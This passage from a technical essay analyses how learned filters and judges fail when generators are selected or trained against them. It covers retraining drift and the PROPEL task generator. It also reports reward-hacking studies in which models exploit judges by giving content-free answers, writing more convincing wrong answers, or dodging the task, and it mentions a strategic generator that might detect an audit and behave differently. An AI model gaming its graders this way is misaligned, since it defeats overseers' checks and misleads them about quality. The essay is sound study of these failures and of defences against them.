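Now suppose that the new generator also writes scoring rules that an agent can satisfy with an empty file, a defect absent from the old data. The new bad candidates are 20% missing files, 40% contradictions and 40% faulty scoring rules. The weight for faulty scoring rules is 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. The two familiar defects contribute 13 percentage points to the false-accept rate, and the new defect contributes anything from 0 to 40. The true rate is therefore between 13% and 53%, and the old labels provide no way to narrow that range. Candidates with faulty scoring rules lie outside the filter's *support*, the range of inputs that its training data covered.

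Researchers who design proteins, molecules and materials ran into this problem early. They often replace slow laboratory measurements with a learned predictor, or *oracle*, and search for designs that it rates highly. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) pointed out that the search has to go beyond the training data, which contain nothing as good as what the designers want. But there the oracle's predictions and its uncertainty estimates both become unreliable. They defined the *oracle gap* as the average difference, over the designs being considered, between the true probability of meeting the target and the oracle's estimate. If the gap were small, designers could trust the oracle's scores, but Fannjiang and Listgarten knew of no clear way to estimate it.

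Their method, autofocusing, retrains the oracle on the original data after every step of the search, with weights like those above. Weighting reduces the effective sample size. If the table's old bad candidates were 1,000 labelled examples, weights of 0.25 and 4 would make them equivalent to about 308 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Weighting also cannot supply labels for kinds of design that are missing from the data.

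Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on superconductors, using the predictions of a model fitted to 21,263 known materials as the true critical temperatures. They trained the oracle on simulated data that resembled the lower-scoring 80% of those materials. With a fixed oracle, four of the six search methods ended with designs whose predicted and true critical temperatures had a rank correlation below 0.1. In the worst case, the typical error was about 27,000 kelvins, for designs with a median true critical temperature of 42 kelvins. Autofocusing raised the true median with all six methods, but the worst oracle was still off by 9,500 kelvins.

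### Where unfamiliar candidates come from

A new generator model can produce answers unlike those the filter was trained on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) compares judges trained on answers from weaker models with judges trained on answers from stronger ones. Nearly all of them were less accurate on the kind of answer they had not trained on. On a set of mathematics problems, the loss was larger for judges that went from weak answers to strong ones than for those that went the other way. A filter faces this shift from weak to strong answers when a team upgrades its generator without retraining the filter.

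Requests for harder tasks, such as the 50-step tasks above, have a similar effect. They usually lower the base rate too, so the bad share rises for two reasons. Stronger selection can also bring in unfamiliar candidates, even when the generator and the requests stay the same. The best of 1,000 candidates may be of a kind that rarely appears among ten, which is why Gao and colleagues suspected extremal Goodhart in their best-of-*n* experiments.

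A filter's mistakes can also push the generator toward outputs that the filter rarely saw in training. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a generator that writes a solution step by step while a learned verifier checks each step. They construct a case in which the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step and the generator tries another route. That route contains an error that is almost absent from the training data, because the expert who supplied the data would have accepted the original step. For the same amount of data, a verifier trained only on the expert's sessions can have a much higher false-accept rate than one trained on its own sessions, by a factor that grows in proportion to the complexity of the rules the verifier could learn. This worst case doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but any pipeline with a retry loop could run into it.

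### Training the generator on what the filter accepted

In a filter-and-retrain loop, the drift accumulates. Let *q*₀(*x*) be the probability that the original generator produces candidate *x*. Among the accepted candidates, the probability of *x* is *q*₀(*x*)*a*(*x*), divided by the overall acceptance rate so that the probabilities add up to one. Assume that retraining is perfect, so that the new generator reproduces exactly this distribution. Filtering its output multiplies each probability by *a*(*x*) again. After *T* rounds,

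*q*ₜ(*x*) is proportional to *q*₀(*x*) × *a*(*x*)ᵀ

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio between two types of candidate by the ratio of their acceptance probabilities.

Suppose that a bad type makes up 1% of the original output, and that the filter accepts 99% of it and 90% of everything else. The ratio of bad outputs to all others then grows by a factor of 1.1 per round.

| Rounds of retraining | Bad type's share of output | Overall acceptance rate |
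|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 54% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 98.9% |

The acceptance rate, which is the easiest number for developers to watch, improves throughout.

A more realistic filter rejects most bad candidates but has one blind spot. Suppose 60% of the generator's initial candidates are good, and the filter accepts 90% of them. Another 39% are ordinary bad candidates, of which it accepts 10%. The remaining 1% are bad candidates in the blind spot, of which it accepts 99%.

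| Rounds of retraining | Bad candidates in output | False-accept rate on that output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 96% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 99% |
| 30 | 23% | 99% |
| 50 | 66% | 99% |

Over the first three rounds, the loop reduces bad candidates from 40% to 2.3%. Nearly all of those that remain are in the filter's blind spot, and they become more common from the fourth round on. An audit after round 3 would show the drop, but it would not reveal the coming rise unless it also measured the current false-accept rate.

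*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for a loop in which people pick their favourite of *K* generated images and the next model trains on the favourites. Each round multiplies an image's probability by a factor between 0 and *K* that is larger for more appealing images. If the first model had some chance of producing the most appealing images, the output converges to the starting distribution restricted to those images, so the model loses diversity. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to people with differing preferences and again finds convergence to a top-scoring set.

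Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing original data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of its starting point. In the 1% example, if half of every training set is original data, the bad type levels off at 1.1%.

### Deterministic filters

A deterministic filter always gives the same candidate the same verdict, so *a*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. In the idealised model, the first round removes everything the filter rejects. After that, the generator produces only candidates that pass, so further rounds remove nothing and the proportion of false accepts stays the same. For the shares to keep shifting as they do in the tables, some acceptance probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1, as they do for a judge whose verdicts vary between calls.

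Real generators learn what accepted candidates have in common and write new candidates, some of which fail, instead of reproducing the accepted ones. A type of candidate that passes 99% of the time can therefore keep becoming more common relative to one that passes 90% of the time, even if the filter's verdict on each candidate is fixed.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video-game projects, and a deterministic filter kept those that launched without errors in the game engine. In each round, they retrained the model on the surviving projects and 111 reference projects. The idealised model predicts that every project would launch after one round. For types of game absent from the training data, the launch rate instead rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%.

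A separate judge, not used in training, counted the games that both launched and followed the design brief. These rose from 5.0 per hundred candidates at the start to 14.4 after three rounds, so the loop improved performance on the goal as well as the proxy, but the proxy improved faster. Dividing these figures by the launch rates suggests that the share of launching games that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

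Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a laxer filter, which only checked that the engine could open the project. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. Retraining on the same number of projects that this filter accepted left the launch rate at 8.6%, with none of the gain seen with the original filter.

A second experiment, on programming problems, varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. The gain was 7.4 percentage points when all the solutions were correct and 3.6 when half were, so it was roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the filter made no measurable difference, as long as enough were left to fill the training set. For this kind of loop, then, a filter that rejects many good candidates is much less of a problem than one that accepts bad ones.

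### Short-run gains and the long-run limit

The theory in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a case in which a deterministic filter does keep shifting the generator. The generator is a linear regression model that adds fresh noise to its predictions in every round, so it always produces some points that the filter rejects. The filter has its own estimate of the true relationship and accepts any point close enough to that estimate.

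The first theorem concerns a single round. Rejecting stray points reduces the random error in the generator's estimate but pulls that estimate towards the filter's. If the filter is nearly right and enough points survive, the generator improves. Under the second theorem, which covers many rounds, the generator's estimate converges to the filter's wherever it started, provided the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Making the filter stricter affects only the speed of convergence. A slightly biased filter can therefore improve a poor generator for several rounds and then hold it back or make it worse.

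Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in an image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits. In each round they kept the 10% of its images that a second model rated most realistic. After 40 rounds the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real digits. But the strongest rating model was trained on all 60,000 real digits. With rating models trained on fewer, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

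Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove that a retraining round cannot yield a better estimate of the real distribution than the best one obtainable from the original data, unless it brings in new information about that distribution. The gains described above are compatible with this result because a filter with outside knowledge supplies such information. If the filter learned only from the generator's own training data, any gains would have to come from making better use of that data.

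Even a filter with access to the true values can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a filter that accepts answers within a fixed tolerance of the true value. A tighter tolerance makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, the prediction error can fall and then rise as the tolerance shrinks. Over repeated rounds of full retraining, the original error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the generator's answers. If those answers vary very little, the ones that pass are mostly ones the generator already got right, so it learns little from them.

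The theorems of Yi and colleagues and of Sheen and Zhou are about linear regression, so a pipeline's developers can't use them to work out how many rounds are safe. The theorems do give a reason to distrust early gains as evidence about later rounds.

### PROPEL: training a task generator on a weak classifier

A classifier can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator learns from a score on each candidate. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* with PROPEL, a system meant to generate tasks of the right difficulty for a particular model, the *solver*. A coding or mathematics task counts as useful if the solver succeeds on one to three of eight attempts. Checking this is slow, especially in software repair, where one attempt can take tens of minutes.

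Wolf and colleagues therefore ran the solver on one batch of tasks and used the results to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes a task and predicts whether the task is useful. During reinforcement learning, the generator received a penalty of −0.2 for an invalid task, such as one whose code does not run, and the probe's score for a valid one. Afterwards they ran the solver on newly generated tasks to see how many were useful.

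The generator improved in every setting even though the probes were poor classifiers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and on the others, was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Setting | Useful | Valid | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 3B solver | 10.1% → 20.0% | 67% → 91% | 32% → 74% |
| Coding, 7B solver | 5.3% → 12.6% | 67% → 88% | 29% → 67% |
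| Mathematics, 3B solver | 24.7% → 41.9% | 97% → 96% | 61% → 75% |
| Mathematics, 7B solver | 16.6% → 27.9% | 97% → 96% | 61% → 52% |
| Software bugs, training repositories | 21.8% → 26.6% | 78% → 80% | 74% → 69% |
| Software bugs, unseen repositories | 9.8% → 19.6% | 84% → 75% | 61% → 72% |

In the coding tasks, the solver must reconstruct a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. In the software tasks, the generator plants a bug in a real code repository, and the bug counts as useful if the solver fixes it on some attempts but not all. For software, the last column gives the share of bugs in the most frequently edited file. The usefulness figures for mathematics cover only tasks where two other models agreed on the answer.

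The software results come from a single training run. On unseen repositories, the share of useful bugs roughly doubled, from 6 of 61 before training to 29 of 148 afterwards. The difference is a little less than twice its standard error, so the doubling is less certain than in coding, where Wolf and colleagues averaged over several runs.

### Why so weak a classifier helped

Some of the gain in coding came from the validity check, which is exact. Before training, about 15% of the valid tasks were useful for the 3B solver. If that share had stayed the same while validity rose from 67% to 91%, useful tasks would have risen from 10.1% to 13.8% of the total, a bit over a third of the actual improvement. Validity hardly changed in mathematics, so the check cannot explain the gain there.

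A weak signal can have a large effect when it is applied many times. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a reward that is sometimes wrong. In their model, the share of bad outputs falls towards zero if the true-accept rate *t* is larger than the false-accept rate *f*, and rises towards one if *f* is larger. The size of the difference mainly affects how fast this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. Balanced accuracies of 0.59 to 0.66 correspond to a difference between *t* and *f* of 0.19 to 0.32, which is small but positive.

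By the filter-and-retrain formula, three perfect rounds with *t* = 65% and *f* = 35% would raise the share of useful tasks from 10% to 17%, 28% and then 42%. PROPEL's share of useful coding tasks reached only 20%. A penalty on moving away from the original generator limited the increase, and the probe probably also became less accurate as the tasks changed. Rad and colleagues note that *t* and *f* may drift during training. In the blind-spot example, *t* − *f* falls from 0.78 to −0.06 in three rounds.

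A weak score can also be easier to learn from than an accurate but sparse one. When Wolf and colleagues used the real solver's results as the reward for coding tasks, only 14.0% of the tasks became useful, even though this took more than twice as many solver attempts. This is probably because the training algorithm compares tasks in groups of four. If a tenth of tasks are useful, about two thirds of the groups contain none, and the solver's results then don't distinguish between valid tasks, whereas the probe ranks the valid tasks in every group.

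For this to work, the probe's scores have to differ among the tasks the generator writes. Across twelve probes, the ones whose rewards varied more before training tended to produce larger gains in reward during short runs (a correlation of 0.74). However, most of this correlation came from the difference between coding and mathematics, and there was no such relationship among the six coding probes.

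### What the probe missed

Nearly three quarters of the coding tasks for the 3B solver ended up being about sorting. Tests on the real solver confirmed that more tasks were useful, so the individual tasks were not worse, but a training set also needs variety, which the reward did not measure. This is partly an adversarial effect too, because the generator trained directly on the probe's scores.

Bugs in unseen repositories went wrong differently. Before training, 72% of them were so easy that the solver fixed them every time, and 18% were so hard that it never did. Afterwards, 20% were too easy and 61% too hard. This seems to reflect an oversimplified rule that harder bugs are more useful, which is usually true when most bugs are too easy but not once most are too hard. This explanation is uncertain, because the probe's scores on held-out repositories tended to be higher for bugs the solver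 fixed more often. The share of valid bugs in unseen repositories also fell, from 84% to 75%, but this matters less for the quality of the training set because the exact check still catches invalid bugs.

Wolf and colleagues tried several ways to limit the concentration on one topic, including varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator. A weaker penalty gave more useful tasks but less variety, and the weakest setting made the mathematics generator collapse completely. This fits the loop derivation by Ferbach and colleagues, in which a weaker penalty acts like more rounds. They show that when people choose among very many images, *T* rounds of the loop give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/*T*.

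Another variant used two probes and rewarded each task with the lower of their scores. A third variant paired the original probe with a second one, trained to reject tasks from the dominant topic and valid tasks that the original probe had scored as useful but that proved too easy or too hard for the solver. It again used the lower score as the reward. The table gives the results for coding with the 3B solver.

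| Reward | Useful | Valid | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.1% | 67% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 91% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83% | 69% |
| Lower score of the original probe and one trained on its mistakes | 15.3% | 84% | 32% |

Taking the lower score of two ordinary probes barely reduced the concentration on one topic here, and the change was well within the variation between runs. The reduction was larger with the 7B solver, where the top topic's share fell from 67% to 54%, but useful tasks also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. Combined with the original probe, the probe trained on mistakes restored the original variety and kept about half of the gain in useful tasks, though this was tested in only one run. When Wolf and colleagues used it alone, the generator switched to very easy string-manipulation tasks. Almost all of them were valid, but only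 1.8% were useful, and the solver got 89% of them right on all eight attempts.

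## When does the generator learn the filter itself?

PROPEL's generator received only a score for each task, yet its tasks shifted towards whatever the probe rated highly. Other generators have the filter's criteria in their prompts, and a capable enough model might infer what a filter is likely to accept. All of these cases can count as adversarial Goodhart, but they differ greatly in how much information the generator has about the filter.

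### Three grades of adaptation

Suppose that a filter overrates tasks with long descriptions, and that a fifth of the generator's tasks have them.

A *blind* generator gets no information about the filter's verdicts. Long descriptions pass more often, so they make up more than a fifth of the kept set, but the generator continues to write them at the same rate.

A *responsive* generator receives the filter's verdicts as feedback, or its developers train it on them. Long descriptions become more common in its output because earlier ones passed the filter. This can happen without the generator having a model of the filter, just as bacteria can become resistant to a drug without having a model of the drug.

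A *strategic* generator has an internal model of the filter and chooses what to write partly by predicting whether the filter will accept it. If it read that the developers had switched to a filter that favors short descriptions, it would start writing short ones at once. A responsive generator would keep writing long ones until the filter had rejected enough of them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make a similar distinction for language models in general. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the process that grades it and its beliefs about this process guide its behaviour. A model can consistently earn high rewards without doing either. The two kinds of model may behave identically as long as the grader keeps rewarding the same things, so we can't tell from a high acceptance rate which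 kind a generator is.

### Where "adversarial" begins

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for both responsive and strategic generators. They divide the category according to what gives the agent its reason to act. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has a goal of its own and knows which metric the designers will select on. In a cobra effect, the designers create the incentive themselves by rewarding the agent for the metric:

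agent's new goal = agent's old goal + designers' metric

In their model of adversarial misalignment, the metric is the designers' goal plus an unrelated error *X*, and the agent only has to select for a high value of its own goal multiplied by *X*. For example, a generator that favours a certain software library and has learned that the filter overrates long descriptions could write long descriptions for tasks that use the library and short ones for tasks that don't. The library would be no more common than before among the candidates, but the filter would make it over-represented among those that pass.

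Cobra effects come in two forms. In the normal form, the agent changes something that affects the metric but not the goal, such as adding a passing mention to a rubric to satisfy ClawEnvKit's coverage check. In the non-causal form, the agent only adds its own selection pressure, which worsens regressional effects or causes extremal ones. Training a generator on acceptance fits the non-causal form, so by this definition it is adversarial even if the generator has no representation of the filter.

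Gao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model "actively manipulates the proxy". They judged their own models too weak to do this. But besides selecting the best of *n* answers, they trained models by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores, and Manheim and Garrabrant would count that training as a cobra effect.

The results give the narrower reading some support. For a given proxy score, training and best-of-*n* selection produced broadly similar gold scores, and training eventually reached a higher peak. The gap between proxy and gold score was also almost the same for a generator with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. If the generators had been learning the proxy's weaknesses, training should have done more damage than selection, and the larger generator more than the smaller. But Gao and colleagues compared only two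 sizes, and they warned that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a proxy.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad. Regressional and extremal effects have statistical definitions, while "adversarial" refers to the agents involved, so the same failure can belong to two categories. The post comes to accept this mixture but still argues for subdividing the category. One proposal separates rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards with "misshapen gradients", where the maximum is in the right place but the path to it misleads the agent. Another singles out cases where deceiving the designers is easier than doing what they want.

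Manheim agreed in a reply under the post that the adversarial case was less clear than the others. In later work, Manheim had concluded that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the same failure can be called "adversarial" because of why the candidates changed and "regressional" or "extremal" because of the kind of error that resulted.

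The broad definition seems more useful for people who run pipelines, because once a generator responds to verdicts, the false-accept rate depends on the filter's past decisions, whether or not anything models the filter. The narrow definition matters because a strategic generator might also detect an audit and behave differently during it.

### How information about the filter reaches the generator

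There are five main channels.

- **Acceptance criteria in the prompt.** ClawEnvKit's generator receives the coverage requirement before it writes its first candidate, so it can adapt without a single rejection.
- **Rejection feedback.** POSEIDON's validator returns a diagnosis and suggested revisions, and SWE-Universe, a pipeline for software-engineering environments, has a feedback loop too. The generator's weights stay the same, so the adaptation normally lasts only as long as the feedback stays in its context.
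- **Reward.** In reinforcement learning, the filter's verdict or score determines which outputs become more likely. The change persists and applies to all later tasks.
- **Fine-tuning on accepted outputs.** In a filter-and-retrain loop, the generator sees only what passed. Some training methods also use the rejected candidates, as examples to avoid.
- **A shared model.** If one model does both jobs, no message has to pass between generator and filter. A model that overlooks a contradiction while writing a task may well overlook it again when judging the task.

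A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, or 0.68 bits if the filter accepts 18% of candidates, as it did on the hard themes earlier. A written diagnosis can name the criterion a candidate failed, which the generator would otherwise have to infer from many verdicts. Detailed feedback is therefore the fastest way to repair candidates, but also the fastest way to reveal the filter's criteria to the generator.

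*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the reward and shared-model channels. It trains a detector to find hallucinations (claims that a source document does not support) and uses a generator to write practice examples for it. Both start from the same base model. The detector judges each claim ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of misses. A claim the detector misses every time gives no reward, because it may be too hard to learn from.

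The generator soon got around the task by writing truthful answers, most of which the detector correctly left unflagged. A truthful answer that the detector mistakenly flagged once in ten tries would earn a reward of 0.9 and then enter the detector's training set labeled "hallucination".

Yang and colleagues responded with two gates. A claim now had to leave out the correct answer or name something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then produced refusals and meaningless replies, which also leave out the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for those. In both rounds, the reward didn't test for something that mattered, and training favored outputs that scored well without it, which can happen even if the generator isn't strategic.

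### Which flaw a trained generator exploits first

Some judge models accept answers with no content, such as stray punctuation or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Testing the judge reveals these flaws but doesn't show which ones a generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of content-free answer. The judge could see the correct answer, and a hidden check recorded whether each of the model's answers was correct.

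A flaw can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × judge's false-accept rate for that flaw

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Each step in their runs had 256 answers. The following table uses invented flaws to show the arithmetic.

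| Flaw | Share of answers | False-accept rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 15% | 1.5 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| C | 1.2% | 70% | 2.2 |

Flaw C should win the race, although the model produces flaw A more often and the judge accepts flaw B more often.

The model almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), so before the reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with some replaced by exploits. They included each kind of exploit at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% and rotated the doses across three starting models. The same judge therefore scored models that favoured different exploits, while its error rates stayed the same.

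The 36 main runs used seven judges. In 12 of these runs, the model began to exploit a flaw, meaning that wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. In all 12, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The false-accept rate alone predicted the first exploited flaw in 6 runs, and how often the model initially produced each flaw predicted it in 2. In 5 runs, the first exploited flaw was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the model produced most often.

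The size of this advantage is partly due to the experiment's design, because Lyu and colleagues deliberately made some flaws more frequent than others. If a model produced all flaws equally often, exposure and the false-accept rate would rank them identically. Six further runs tested exposure more directly. Each starting model had only two planted flaws, making up 3% to 3.8% of its fine-tuning data, and Lyu and colleagues chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently. The ranking by exposure was correct in all six runs.

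A flaw's exposure also predicted when the model would begin exploiting it. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, and each exploited flaw had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. This looks like the behavior of a responsive model, which finds an exploit by chance and repeats it. A strategic model with knowledge of the judge could have immediately exploited the flaw with the highest false-accept rate, even if it had rarely produced that flaw before.

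A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored only 93.3% but was exploited in just one run. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the content-free answers over 60% of the time, while the original model accepted them 13% and 37% of the time.

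### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Of the 21 runs with planted flaws on hard problems, 12 ended in exploitation. None of the 12 runs on easy problems did. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), offers an explanation. For every problem it samples a group of answers, here eight, and reinforces each according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, an accepted answer lies 1 − *q* above the average, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). The weight of an accepted answer is therefore

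√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

The judges accepted about a fifth of the early answers on hard problems, which gives a weight of about 1.9, and nearly two thirds on easy problems, which gives a weight of about 0.7. Each successful exploit therefore moved the model about 2.6 times as far on hard problems as on easy ones.

An exploit also becomes more common, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's ordinary answers. An exploit that passes 50% of the time tends to spread when honest attempts pass 20% of the time, but not when they pass 65% of the time. Adjusting exposure for this made exposure slightly better at separating the flaws that took over from those that did not. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the contrast between them.

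This resembles the "misshapen gradients" in the forum post. The judges accepted nearly all correct answers, so a model that could solve every problem would gain little or nothing by cheating. A weak model on hard problems finds the exploit first. If environment generators behave the same way under this kind of training, requesting harder environments is risky both because fewer candidates are good and because each false accept influences the generator more strongly.

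### What happened when researchers blocked a flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one flaw outright. In two of them they blocked the flaw with the highest false-accept rate, and this didn't change which flaw came first. In the other two they blocked the flaw that had originally come first, and another took its place only 10 and 20 steps later than the original. Exposure had correctly predicted which flaw would come first in three of the four repeated runs, and the false-accept rate had done so in none. The one wrong prediction from exposure involved a flaw that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the model's ordinary answers, so the filter gave it almost no advantage.

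Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once that exploit fills most of a group, the group's average approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, so only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In three of the six two-flaw runs, the second flaw had replaced the first by the end of training. A developer who measures the false-accept rate soon after exploitation begins may therefore see a lower rate than the final one.

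One judge, xVerify, accepted each planted answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run against it led to exploitation. That is encouraging, but all of this evidence comes from one small model, 300 training steps and 14 known kinds of flaw. A larger model might find other kinds.

### More convincing wrong answers

A simple rule can catch an answer that consists of punctuation, but a wrong answer that looks right is much harder to catch. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies this harder case. One model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. To keep accuracy low, the required answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning. A hidden check compared the model's answers with the true solutions.

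After two rounds of training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model approved 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers that passed after training were cleanly structured but had faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that passed before, and didn't rely on tricks of length or layout.

The effect on a filtered training set is smaller than the approval rate suggests. In the run Zhou describes as the most conservative of three, the false-accept rate rose from 65% to 91%, while the true-accept rate stayed at about 96%. By the formula for the bad share, wrong answers made up 72% of accepted answers before training and 79% after it. Since 79% to 80% of all answers were wrong throughout, filtering lowered the share of wrong answers by 7 to 8 percentage points before training and by at most about one point afterward.

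To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou ran the same training with a reward for correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed. When the reward was the judge's verdict, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. So the training algorithm alone did not inflate approval.

The damage also depended on how often the model was wrong. With *A* for accuracy, the gap between approval and accuracy is

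gap = (1 − *A*)*f* − *A*(1 − *t*)

which can't exceed 1 − *A*. When the model could reason step by step and got about 84% of a related set of problems right, the gap was only 9 points, even though the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was used in both roles, exploitation did not always occur. Three of five training runs showed the same inflation, and two showed none.

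### Why the errors also fooled other judges

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The first three columns below come from the same conservative run, and the last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Judge | False accepts before | False accepts after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 96% → 97% |
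| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 75% → 65% |

After training, every judge accepted more of the generator's wrong answers. If the generator had learned the peculiarities of one judge, its new errors should have fooled that judge and few others. The generator never saw the verdicts of Llama or Gemma, so whatever it learned about them must also be true of Qwen. The simplest explanation is that all of these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and that training made the wrong answers look more plausible. A generator can exploit this shared weakness without knowing anything about a particular judge.

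The transfer was only partial, though. Llama's false-accept rate rose by 9 points, compared with 20 to 26 for the Qwen judges. Llama also accepted fewer correct answers than before, which accounts for slightly more than half of the decline in its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Part of what the generator learned may therefore be specific to the Qwen family.

A replication without any training supports the idea of a shared weakness. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When the judge selected the best of 16, it approved about 88% of the selected programs but only 29% passed, a gap of 59 points. A larger Qwen judge also approved too many of the same programs, with a gap of 38 points.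 The generator received no feedback from either judge, so the convincing errors must already have been present in its ordinary output, although training makes them more common.

### An ensemble of three judges

Requiring several judges to agree seems a natural defence, but like the second filter in pipeline A, it depends on independent errors.

Suppose that half of all wrong answers are plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false-accept rate of 45%. If the errors were independent, all three would accept 9% of the wrong answers. In fact they accept 26%, nearly all of them plausible. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 51%, even though the judges have not changed.

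Zhou proves a general version of this. If each judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, no voting rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favour can reliably reject answers that every judge finds highly plausible. In the run shown in the table, an ensemble of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that required all three to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. It would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. Across all three runs, the ensemble accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

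Using the ensemble as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the ensemble rose from 56% to 85%. After training against a single judge, that share was 77%, though on a larger set of questions. A generator that has to satisfy three judges can't succeed by exploiting a quirk of one, so training pushes it towards errors that convince them all.

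### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to work out the problem independently and to reject the answer if in doubt helped less than one might expect, as the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer.

Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that the candidate influences the judge's supposedly independent solution. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. A false-accept rate of 71.9% is far above that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently.

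The judge did equally well when it solved the problems without seeing the candidates. When this version provided the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds in three separate runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

These results are impressive, but the experiment gave the judge a large advantage. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the generator, which had to answer without showing its reasoning, solved about 20%. On the coding problems, where the models could reason, an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell from 38 to 23 points when it committed to its own answer first. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64.

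The method also requires answers that can be compared for an exact match. A judge of environments could use it to check a task's stated answer, but not the environment itself, because there is no single correct environment to write down and compare. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead.

### Do any models represent the filter?

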